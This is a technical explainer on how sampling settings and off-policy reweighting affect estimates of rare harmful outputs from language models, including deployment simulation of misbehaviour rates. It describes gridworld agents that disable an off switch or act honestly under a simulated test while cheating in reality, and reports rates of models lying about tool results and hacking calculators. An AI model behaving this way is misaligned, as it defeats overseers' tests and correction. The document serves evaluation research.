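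Sampling settings fit this definition if $\pi$ stands for the model's unscaled probabilities. One of Langlois and Everitt's examples is a rule that forbids some actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which is what top-k and top-p sampling do to tokens. Temperature also fits, because it changes the probabilities used to draw tokens without changing $\pi$.

Leike and colleagues had attributed the whisky result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict how an agent responds when something modifies its actions. Sarsa's update needs a next action, which can then be either the one drawn from the agent's own policy (virtual Sarsa) or the one the agent performs (empirical Sarsa). They also tested an evolution strategy, which ignores individual moves and searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

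Their second test used another environment from Leike and colleagues. The agent's route passes a square where a supervisor halts it half the time, and the agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the off switch.

| Algorithm | What its estimate uses | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action drawn from its own policy | Yes | No |
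| Empirical Sarsa | Next action really performed | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward received | No | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. An algorithm avoids the whisky only if it estimates value from the actions actually taken, after modification, and estimating value this way also leads it to disable the off switch. Counting every modification therefore makes an agent safer in the whisky environment but less safe in the off-switch environment. For the whisky test, Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the drunk agent's random moves away from the gold, so their result shows which algorithms respond to the modification but not how much ordinary noise would reduce the agent's reward.

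In a third experiment, which models testing, an agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one but gets the other one 10% of the time. It can complete either task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 2 points in the real task and 0 in the simulation, and cheating earns 1 point more in each. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a 3-point penalty.

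Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and cheated everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them and their expected reward was −2.6. Empirical Sarsa also cheated everywhere but chose the simulation, for an expected reward of 0.6. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves honestly in simulation and cheats in reality. Its expected reward is 2.7, compared with 1.8 for full honesty. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here because their low scores make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

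The search produces this result if it favours policies that pass the simulated test, even if the agent does no planning. Developers make a similar selection when they stop unlearning as soon as a model passes a test that uses greedy decoding.

### What carries over to language models

Risk depends on the policy that chooses the actions, including its randomness. If a product samples its answers, judging its risk by a greedy evaluation is the same mistake as judging the cliff-walking agents with their random moves switched off. Importance weights can correct for some differences between the tested and deployed policies, but not for answers that the tested policy could never produce.

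Small risks also add up over many steps. An AI agent that takes 50 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, has a 4.9% chance of making at least one. Testing single actions would make such an agent look very safe, so an evaluator has to run whole tasks. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a language model may repeat an error for the same reason each time, or notice and correct it, and either would change the 4.9% figure.

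### Where the analogy fails

In cliff walking, the greedy move is the one with the highest estimated value, but a language model's top token is the one with the highest probability, which may not have the highest value. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a correct answer half the time, while the second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. Sampling at $T=1$ gives a correct answer 66% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the first opening, even though the second leads to a correct answer more often.

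Switching off the random moves would improve both cliff-walking agents, but greedy decoding can make a language model worse. Models that write out long chains of reasoning, for example, sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. In one experiment in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a model had to explore branching paths, and under greedy decoding or at a low temperature it kept returning to the same one or two. A higher temperature reduced the looping but did not correct the learning errors that had caused it. So a greedy test of a language model doesn't measure the model at its best, although the term's use in Q-learning might suggest that it does.

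The exploring agent's noise also differs from sampling noise because the agent picks its random moves uniformly, so a step off the cliff is as likely as a harmless step back. A language model samples from its predicted probabilities, which may give a dangerous token a chance of 3% or one in a billion. If the model instead picked uniformly from its whole vocabulary at 10% of positions, nearly 90% of answers would contain a uniformly picked token within the first twenty tokens, and the text would be mostly nonsense.

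An evaluator can tell the cliff-walking agent's chance of a wrong step from its exploration rate, but can tell almost nothing about a language model's chance of a harmful answer from the temperature alone, because that chance also depends on the prompt. If its exploration rate is fixed, the cliff-walking agent can become safer only by keeping away from the edge, whereas training can make a language model's dangerous tokens less likely, to an extent that depends partly on the temperature used in training.

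### Which temperature training optimises for

Reinforcement learning for language models usually works by sampling several answers to a prompt, called rollouts, scoring them and making the better ones more likely. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training on rollouts at temperature $T$ tries to increase

$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(T)}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

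where $\pi^{(T)}$ is the model sampled at that temperature. The noise is part of the objective, so this kind of training is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning.

The comparison holds only if the update accounts for the temperature. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that rollouts sampled at any temperature other than 1 come from a different distribution than the one defined by the model's unscaled probabilities. If the update uses the unscaled probabilities, training becomes off-policy.

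Langlois and Everitt show in a small example how badly such a mismatch can hurt performance. They gave an agent three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 point, but the environment more often carried out the actions that the policy made less likely. The evolution strategy adapted and averaged 0.55 points. REINFORCE, an ancestor of the methods used on language models, averaged −0.54, the worst result of the five algorithms. It probably did badly because it adjusted its policy as if that policy had drawn the actions directly. No ordinary sampling setting reverses a model's preferences like this, so a mismatch in temperature should do much less damage.

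Published experiments often use a temperature of 1. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) trained a student model with 1.7 billion parameters on its own answers, guided by a teacher model's probabilities. Setting both models' temperatures to 1 worked better than setting both to 0.8, and better than setting the student's to 1 and the teacher's to 0.2.

Other researchers use different sampling temperatures. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) includes training runs at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that more varied rollouts helped early in training, though this may depend on the model. According to *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025), practitioners still pick the temperature by trial and error, and the best choice can change as training progresses. It proposes sampling each prompt at several temperatures, so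 training optimises for a mixture of them. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the model to set its own temperature as it generates text. These are research setups, so they don't establish what the large AI companies use.

None of them optimises for greedy decoding, because greedy rollouts from the same prompt would all be identical. A method that learns by comparing answers to one prompt would then have no differences to learn from.

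### What this means for greedy tests

A greedy test therefore measures a policy that training did not directly optimise and that users do not normally encounter. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that providers usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops.

Low-temperature training can hide a risk that appears at higher temperatures. The earlier prompt's harm probability is 3% at $T=1$ but about 0.1% at $T=0.5$. Eight rollouts of that prompt would include at least one harmful answer 22% of the time at $T=1$, but only 0.8% of the time at $T=0.5$. A developer who trained at $T=0.5$ would rarely see the problem, and a greedy test would miss it completely. If training at $T=1$ reduced the harm probability to 0.1%, the same two-option arithmetic would give about one in a million at $T=0.5$.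 Training at a higher temperature than the product uses can therefore provide a safety margin, as long as the rollouts remain coherent enough to score.

Top-p sampling in training can remove the warning altogether. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) describes a setup for maths problems that samples eight rollouts per prompt at $T=1$ and top-p 0.95. If a developer used these settings for safety training, the 3% prompt would never produce a harmful rollout, but it could still produce harmful answers in a product that uses top-p 1.

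In the same setup, validation used top-p 0.7 to reduce the variance of the results. This is reasonable for comparing maths scores but risky for measuring harm, because it can reduce variance by excluding harmful answers. If a prompt had a 75% chance of a refusing opening and a 25% chance of a compliant one, validation would sample only the refusing opening. The prompt would look safe, although a quarter of the training rollouts would be compliant.

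Long training may narrow these differences. If one kind of answer always scores best, $J_T$ is highest when the model gives it all the probability, and temperature then hardly matters. But training moves the model towards that point only while the rollouts receive different scores. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer relative to the average for its prompt, so a group of eight refusals with equal scores produces no update. As a harmful answer becomes rarer, more of the groups for its prompt contain only such refusals, and progress slows before the probability of harm reaches zero.

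## Estimating risk under one setting from answers sampled under another

An evaluator may have thousands of labelled answers sampled at $T=1$ and need the harm rate of a product that runs at $T=0.7$. Sampling and judging a new set costs money, and the old set may be enough. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to judge another. Here, it gives more weight to answers that are more likely at $T=0.7$ than at $T=1$, and less weight to those that are less likely.

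### Reweighting the answers

Let $\pi$ be the policy of interest and $q$ the policy that produced the answers. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the harm probability unchanged:

$$h_\pi(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,J(x,y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,J(x,y)$$

The fraction is the importance weight $w(y)$. The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from $q$, so $n$ such answers give the estimate

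$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i)$$

For the prompt with a 3% harm probability, 1,000 answers at $T=1$ include about 30 harmful ones. A compliant opening has a probability of 0.692% at $T=0.7$, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.00692/0.03, or 0.231. The 30 weights add up to 6.9, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.7%, which agrees with the temperature formula.

The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. A fresh sample of the same size, 1,000 answers drawn at $T=0.7$, would include only about seven harmful answers and give a standard error of 0.26 points. Direct sampling would need about 4,400 answers to match the reweighted estimate's precision.

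Reweighting from a low temperature to a higher one loses precision instead. Harmful answers to this prompt are so rare at $T=0.5$ that each one gets a weight of 31.4 when estimating the risk at $T=1$. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 38% chance of including no harmful ones, which makes the estimate 0. One harmful answer gives an estimate of 3.1%, and two give 6.3%. The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from a single sample can be badly wrong.

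### Temperature acts on every token

The weight of a complete answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the answers come from $T=1$ and the product uses temperature $T$, both without truncation, then

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{p_t^{\,1/T-1}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^{1/T}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the token that the model chose at position $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An evaluator therefore needs all the next-token probabilities at each position. A service that returns only the probability of the chosen token doesn't provide enough.

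Raising the probability of the whole answer to the power $1/T$ and rescaling once at the end does not reproduce real sampling, which applies temperature at each token. Suppose that every refusal to the example prompt has the same text, while compliance splits evenly among ten texts with a probability of 0.003 each. Real sampling at $T=0.7$ complies 0.69% of the time, because temperature does not change the even split among the ten texts. The whole-answer shortcut gives 0.26%, because it reduces the probability of each compliant text according to how small that text's own probability is. Harmful answers usually vary more than refusals, so the shortcut will tend to understate harm at temperatures below 1. As $T$ approaches zero, it also selects the most probable complete answer, which can differ from the greedy one.

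### Answers that the first policy cannot give

Reweighting can't supply answers that the evaluator's sampling setting made impossible. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give the general requirement, known as the support condition, in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. For a harm rate, the sampling distribution $q$ must have a positive probability of producing every harmful answer that the target distribution $\pi$ can produce.

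Greedy decoding and top-p 0.95 both violate this condition on the example prompt. Under either setting the model always refuses, so even a million answers give an estimate of 0 for $T=1$, however they are weighted.

The weights do at least show how much harm the sample could have missed. The refusing opening has a probability of 1 under top-p 0.95 and 0.97 at $T=1$, so its weight is 0.97. In general, the average weight estimates how often $\pi$ would give an answer that $q$ could also have given. Here that leaves 3% of answers that $q$ could not have given, which is an upper limit on the missed harm. The same arithmetic applies to single tokens in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the weight of a token sampled with top-k equals the total probability of the $k$ surviving tokens and so can't exceed one. The limit soon becomes useless as answers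 get longer. If the surviving tokens hold 97% of the probability at each of 200 positions, the average weight is 0.2%, and the missed harm could be as high as 99.8%.

Answers sampled without truncation can be used to estimate risk under truncated sampling. Answers drawn at $T=1$ with top-p 1 can include any answer that a product with top-p 0.95 can produce, and the evaluator gives a weight of zero to those containing a token that the product's truncation would discard. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with delayed data, describes two ways to avoid the support problem in training. One is to apply the same truncation when computing the updates, and the other, which its experiments use, is to sample without truncation. Evaluators who expect to reweight their answers later should also sample without truncation, because reweighting can't recover answers that truncation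 excluded.

### How long answers use up the sample

In the example, one token decides everything. A real answer has hundreds of tokens, and each multiplies the weight by a number slightly above or below one. As these ratios accumulate, a few answers end up with enormous weights and most with weights near zero. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

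If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$, and if one weight is far larger than all the others combined, it is close to 1. When the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with variance $s^2$, the effective share $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ is about $e^{-s^2}$ in a large sample. In the table, we assume that each token adds 0.01 to $s^2$.

| Length of answer | Effective share of the sample | What 10,000 answers are worth |
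|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | about 3,700 |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | about 67 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | less than one |

At 1,000 tokens, about 1 answer in 1,300 carries half the total weight on average. Most small samples include no such answer, so their estimates are too low. A small sample that includes a harmful one gives an estimate that is far too high.

A small change in settings is enough to produce a variance of 0.01 per token. For temperatures near 1, each token adds roughly $(1/T-1)^2$ times the variance of its log-probability. If the log-probability has a variance of 1, moving from $T=1$ to $T=0.91$ is enough. The loss is smaller when the model is nearly certain of most tokens, as it was in the training runs of *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where 68% to 85% of tokens had a probability above 0.99.

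Even at the same temperature, two programs that run the same model can produce distributions different enough to affect the estimate. *Stale but Stable* reports a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, on the order of 0.001 between the training software and the sampling software. If that is an average per token, the variance of the log weight grows by about 0.002 per token, and 500 tokens reduce the effective share to 37%.

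Evaluators can avoid some of this loss by leaving out tokens that come after the outcome is certain. If the first 20 tokens determine whether an answer is harmful, the ratios of later tokens average to one and only add noise. Dropping them keeps the estimate unbiased and, at 0.01 per token, leaves an effective share of 82%. But the ratios of all the earlier tokens have to stay in the product. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) explains, for training data, that a single token's ratio can look normal even when the current policy would almost never have reached that point in the text.

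A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good harm estimate, because the formula ignores the labels. When an evaluator reweights the example prompt from $T=0.7$ to $T=1$, the effective share is 93%, but the harm estimate is only as precise as one from a direct sample about a quarter of the size. In the 38% of samples at $T=0.5$ that contain no harmful answer, every weight is the same, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000 even though the estimated harm probability is 0.

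### Estimators that accept some bias

Statisticians have several ways to tame extreme weights. A self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of answers:

$$\hat h_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,J(x,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The self-normalised estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and the weights need only be known up to a constant factor. Its bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. It also needs a sample that includes both refusals and harmful answers. Suppose a product gives harmful answers to a prompt 0.01% of the time, and the evaluator samples from a model that does so 90% of the time. If the evaluator draws ten answers, there is a 35% chance that all are harmful. The self-normalised estimate is then 100%, while the ordinary estimate is 0.011%, very close to the true rate. Self-normalising also hides missing answers. In the top-p example, every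 weight is 0.97, and dividing by their sum removes the only sign that 3% of the answers are absent.

A clipped estimator replaces any weight above a cap $c$ with $c$, which prevents a single answer from dominating the estimate. But clipping can only lower a harm estimate, so it can make a model look safer than it is. With a cap of 2, the example prompt's estimate for $T=1$ from answers at $T=0.7$ would average 1.4% instead of 3%, because the correct weight of each harmful answer is 4.33. For answers of 1,000 tokens with the variance assumed above, a cap of 10 would remove about 70% of the estimated harm if harm and weight were unrelated. Developers often accept clipping in training, where they care more about stable updates than about an exact number. Early in training, each of the clipping and masking rules tested in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*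 affected fewer than 1% of tokens.

A doubly robust estimator adds a prediction of the label. Let $g(v)$ be the predicted chance that an answer starting with token $v$ is harmful, and let $v_i$ be the first token of answer $i$. The estimate is

$$\hat h_{\text{DR}} = \sum_v \pi(v \mid x)\,g(v) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[J(x,y_i)-g(v_i)\right]$$

The evaluator can compute the first term exactly from the model's probabilities. The second term uses the sampled answers to correct errors in the prediction. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 answers sampled at $T=0.5$ and wants the rate at $T=1$. The prediction gives harm a probability of 0.9 after a compliant opening and 0 after a refusing one, which makes the first term 2.7%. If the sample contains no harmful answer, the estimate stays at 2.7% instead of falling to 0. If it contains one, the estimate is 3.0%.

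The estimator is called doubly robust because it can be right in two ways. With correct weights, it is unbiased for any prediction chosen in advance. If the prediction matches every label, the correction term is zero and errors in the weights don't matter. If both the weights and the prediction are wrong, the estimate can be biased. Fitting the prediction to the same answers used in the correction term can also introduce bias.

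Re and colleagues avoid that bias with cross-fitting: they fit the prediction on one part of the sample and apply it to another. Their estimator predicts the outcome at every position in the answer and uses the next-token probabilities to average over the tokens the model could have chosen there. A perfect prediction would remove the sampling error entirely. In practice predictions are imperfect, so the gain depends on how well the outcome can be predicted from a partial answer.

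### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Reweighting made the estimate more precise in the first example because harmful answers were more common at $T=1$ than at $T=0.7$. The ideal $q$ would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as $\pi$ does. Every weight would then equal $h_\pi(x)$, so a single answer would be enough to determine the harm probability. Building such a model would require knowing in advance which answers are harmful, but an evaluator can try to approximate it.

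Angell and colleagues, whose brute-force counts appeared earlier, did this by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. They recorded the model's hidden states, also called activations, for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gave a refusal direction $r$. During generation they removed part of this direction from each activation vector $a$:

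$$a' = a - \lambda\, r r^{\top} a, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces more harmful answers, but the text also departs further from what the original model would write, which makes the weights less even. Two adjustments bring the unsafe model closer to the original. The first mixes their probabilities at each token:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{unsafe}} + \alpha\,\pi$$

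This satisfies the support condition for any $\alpha$ above zero, and no single token can have a weight above $1/\alpha$. In the second, the unsafe model generates only the first few tokens and the original model generates the rest. The later tokens have a weight of exactly one, so the problem of long answers is limited to the opening. This works well if whether a model refuses depends mostly on its first few tokens.

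Angell and colleagues chose $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and the switching point for each model by searching over settings on 10% of the StrongReject requests, then used the same settings for every request. The search favours settings that give high probability to the harmful answers the original model is most likely to produce. In their tests, the chosen settings gave a smaller error than other steering strengths.

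### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers per request with counts from 10,000 directly sampled answers, and most agreed closely. They report that reweighting needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate a harmful answer's probability from 500 answers even when it is near 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 directly sampled answers would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

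The evidence is weaker for low probabilities because the direct counts are unreliable there. At a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, and Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which that happened. This exclusion biases the remaining counts upward. For a true probability of 1 in 100,000, they average about 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. The comparison therefore supports the method down to about 1 in 10,000 but provides little evidence about smaller values, such as the earlier figure of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

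An estimate of zero deserves particular caution. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of harm was 0.0, but it was 14% for one rewording of the same request. The unsafe model may have missed the harmful answers that the original model gives to the first wording.

The method also worked for behaviours other than refusal, though the test was small. Angell and colleagues used 40 harmless but leading questions, 20 designed to invite sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 designed to invite hallucination (made-up facts). One asked about the mating habits of the invented Pacific Tree Octopus. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards each trait, and an open OpenAI model scored the answers. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy,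 which was much rarer than hallucination in both models.

### Reworded and unseen prompts

Estimates that need fewer answers make it possible to test many versions of a request. Angell and colleagues estimated a harm probability for each of Grok-3's 7,725 rewordings. Brute-force sampling at 10,000 answers per rewording would have needed 77 million answers per model, while 500 per rewording comes to fewer than 4 million.

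Ordinary rewording changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of 25 alternatives. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is usually too high, so Angell and colleagues sampled 200 ordinary answers to each of the worst rewordings and found that the counts of harmful answers broadly matched the estimates.

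They also tested whether the estimates predict the risk from prompts that the evaluator has not seen. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of the evaluated prompts have a harm probability above 10%, for instance, a batch of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues calculated $F$ from a random 30% of the rewordings, and the predictions from it closely matched the remaining 70%.

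That test is easy because, with 25 rewordings of each request, a random split puts versions of practically every request in both groups. The "unseen" prompts therefore covered familiar topics in new words. A harder test would keep all versions of a request in the same group. The calculation also can't predict a harm probability above the highest one in the evaluation set, because it assumes that no prompt has a higher one.

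### What the unsafe model requires

The steering needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to a closed commercial model. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions could need only the ability to write the start of an answer and read the token probabilities.

The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. The formula extends to reasoning models, but the weight then includes every token of the reasoning, of which there may be thousands. Switching back to the original model early would keep the weights stable, but it would help little if the choice between complying and refusing comes near the end of the reasoning. Conversations with several turns also need a simulated user, and the weights multiply across turns.

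A single judge error can distort a reweighted estimate more than a direct one. Suppose the true harm probability is 0.01%, and the unsafe model refuses only 10% of the time while the original model almost always refuses. Each refusal has a weight of about 10. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers, the estimate jumps to about 2%, or 200 times the true value. Evaluators can catch such errors by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights.

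### Reaching rare answers without the weights

Markov chain Monte Carlo can search for rare answers using only the model's outputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from an ordinary answer $y$ and a score $\phi(y)$ for the property of interest. At each step they cut the text at a random point and have the model write a new ending. For answers of equal length, they keep the new version $y'$ with probability

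$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\kappa\left[\phi(y')-\phi(y)\right]}\right)$$

A new answer with a higher score always replaces the current one, and a new answer with a lower score sometimes does. After many steps, the answers follow the model's own distribution multiplied by $e^{\kappa\phi(y)}$, so a larger $\kappa$ makes high-scoring answers more common. The model's probabilities cancel out of the replacement rule because the model itself wrote the new ending. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to see them, but the service must be able to continue a partly written answer.

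Dorman and colleagues then combine the answers from several values of $\kappa$ and reweight them to the original distribution. The reweighting requires unknown normalising constants, which they estimate from the same samples. Re and colleagues point out that the result is only asymptotically unbiased, meaning its bias approaches zero as the sample grows.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, the Markov chain could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Some estimates in the tail still changed by nearly their own size when the chains ran twice as long, so they consider these estimates right only to an order of magnitude. Re and colleagues report that adding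 learned predictions of the kind described above reduced the variance by a median of 12%, which saved the equivalent of about 900,000 generated texts.

Readability is easier to search for than harm because it changes gradually. If a judge labels every refusal 0, the chain cannot favor refusals that are closer to compliance. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a smoother substitute score. The chain can also exploit a flawed score. Many of the texts rated hardest to read were a syllable repeated dozens of times, and a search guided by a harm judge might likewise collect answers that the judge wrongly labels harmful. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) similarly guides unfinished answers by how they are likely to end, which also depends on having a useful signal before the answer is complete.

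### Rare prompts under greedy decoding

All of these methods hold the prompt fixed and study random answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead generate prompts at random and use greedy decoding, so each prompt either produces the unwanted output or doesn't. They then estimate the share of prompts that produce it.

Their models were small, with one, two or four layers, and the prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens. The unwanted output was a particular next token, chosen so that between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts produced it. They ran 4.3 billion prompts to measure the true rates. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to be much use.

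Importance sampling did best. It drew prompts from a distribution that favoured the unwanted token and reweighted them, much as Angell and colleagues reweight answers. Another method split the activations from the final layer into two uncorrelated parts, recombined the parts from different prompts, and counted how many of the billions of artificial combinations would produce the token. It was less accurate, but it works without finding any prompt that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton argue that this could matter when such prompts are too hard to find. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, where finding an input for a given output is infeasible but estimating the output's probability is easy.

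A product's total risk is the average of $h_\pi(x)$ over the prompts that users send, so it depends on randomness in both the prompts and the sampled answers. Wu and Hilton's calculation counts a prompt with a 3% harm probability as zero if its greedy answer is a refusal. An evaluator who samples ten thousand answers to each prompt on a fixed list will still miss a rare prompt that always triggers harm if it isn't on the list.

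*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for rare prompts to complete answers and to closed models. Its method uses a separate model to turn random numbers into prompts, keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, and generates new prompts near them. Repeating this lets a small probability be estimated as a product of larger ones. If three rounds each keep the top tenth and 40% of the final prompts pass the threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.4$, or 0.04%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar staged calculation and guides the search with gradients.

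Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. They used greedy decoding throughout, so their estimates leave out the risk that sampling adds. The prompts were also artificial, and using a different model to generate the prompts changed the estimates. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates of misbehaviour in real use.

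## Predicting misbehaviour rates in deployment

Eshra and colleagues tested artificial prompts, but a product's harm rate depends on what its users ask. A developer that runs an earlier model has a record of those requests and can test a new model on them before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT conversations and the reasoning versions of the GPT-5 series.

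### How the simulation works

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
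4. For each known kind, have a judge label the answers under fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

GPT-5 Thinking was the judge and labelled only the last answer in each conversation. It checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour: eleven kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

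One sampled answer is weak evidence of how likely its prompt is to produce harm. But averaging single answers over 200,000 conversations gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate for those conversations, as long as the sampling settings match the product's. Greedy decoding would not give an unbiased estimate, however many conversations the evaluator used, because it replaces each prompt's harm probability with 0 or 1.

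### On-policy answers to off-policy conversations

The new answer is on-policy, because the candidate model writes it. The conversation before it is off-policy, because the older model wrote the earlier answers and the user was replying to those. Let $c$ be a conversation up to the user's latest message, $d_X(c)$ the share of such conversations when model $X$ is live, and $h_X(c)$ the probability that $X$ misbehaves in its next answer. The real rate for a new model $X$, and the rate simulated from conversations with an old model $Y$, are

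$$r(X)=\sum_c d_X(c)\,h_X(c), \qquad r(X \to Y)=\sum_c d_Y(c)\,h_X(c)$$

The simulated rate can differ from the real rate if the old and new models lead users into different conversations. Suppose the new model invents a tool result in 1% of its answers when an earlier answer in the conversation did the same, and in 0.1% otherwise. If 10% of the old model's conversations contain such an earlier answer, the simulated rate is 0.19%. If the new model invents results less often, and only 2% of its own conversations contain one, the real rate is 0.118%, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.6. If the new model invents results more often than the old one, the forecast is too low, because it leaves out the effect of the new model's earlier invented results on its later answers.

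Importance weights could in principle correct this. If users would write the same messages after the same answers, the ratio $d_X(c)/d_Y(c)$ is proportional to the product of $\pi_X/\pi_Y$ over all the earlier answers. But those answers can be thousands of tokens long, so a few conversations would receive nearly all the weight. Williams and colleagues instead accept the bias and measure its size.

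These weights also couldn't correct for changes in what users ask. Users may bring different requests to a more capable model from the first message on, and the old conversations don't include those requests.

### Whether misbehaviour rises or falls

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They used nine kinds of disallowed content and three model releases, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right about the direction in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

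The gap between the simulation and Challenging Prompts looks smaller if extremism is excluded. The simulation then scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from any of the models, so it registered a tie at all three releases, and each tie counts as a miss. The simulation predicted all three changes correctly, but on very little evidence. Williams and colleagues report that its estimates for extremism lie between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 answers. In a sample of about 200,000 conversations, that is one to three flagged answers, so a single answer more or less probably decided each prediction.

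A developer also can't tell before release which rates will change by half. The 92% measures how well the method did on large changes identified afterwards, not the chance that a predicted rise will happen.

### How close the rates came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The summary also reports that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 answers.

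| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

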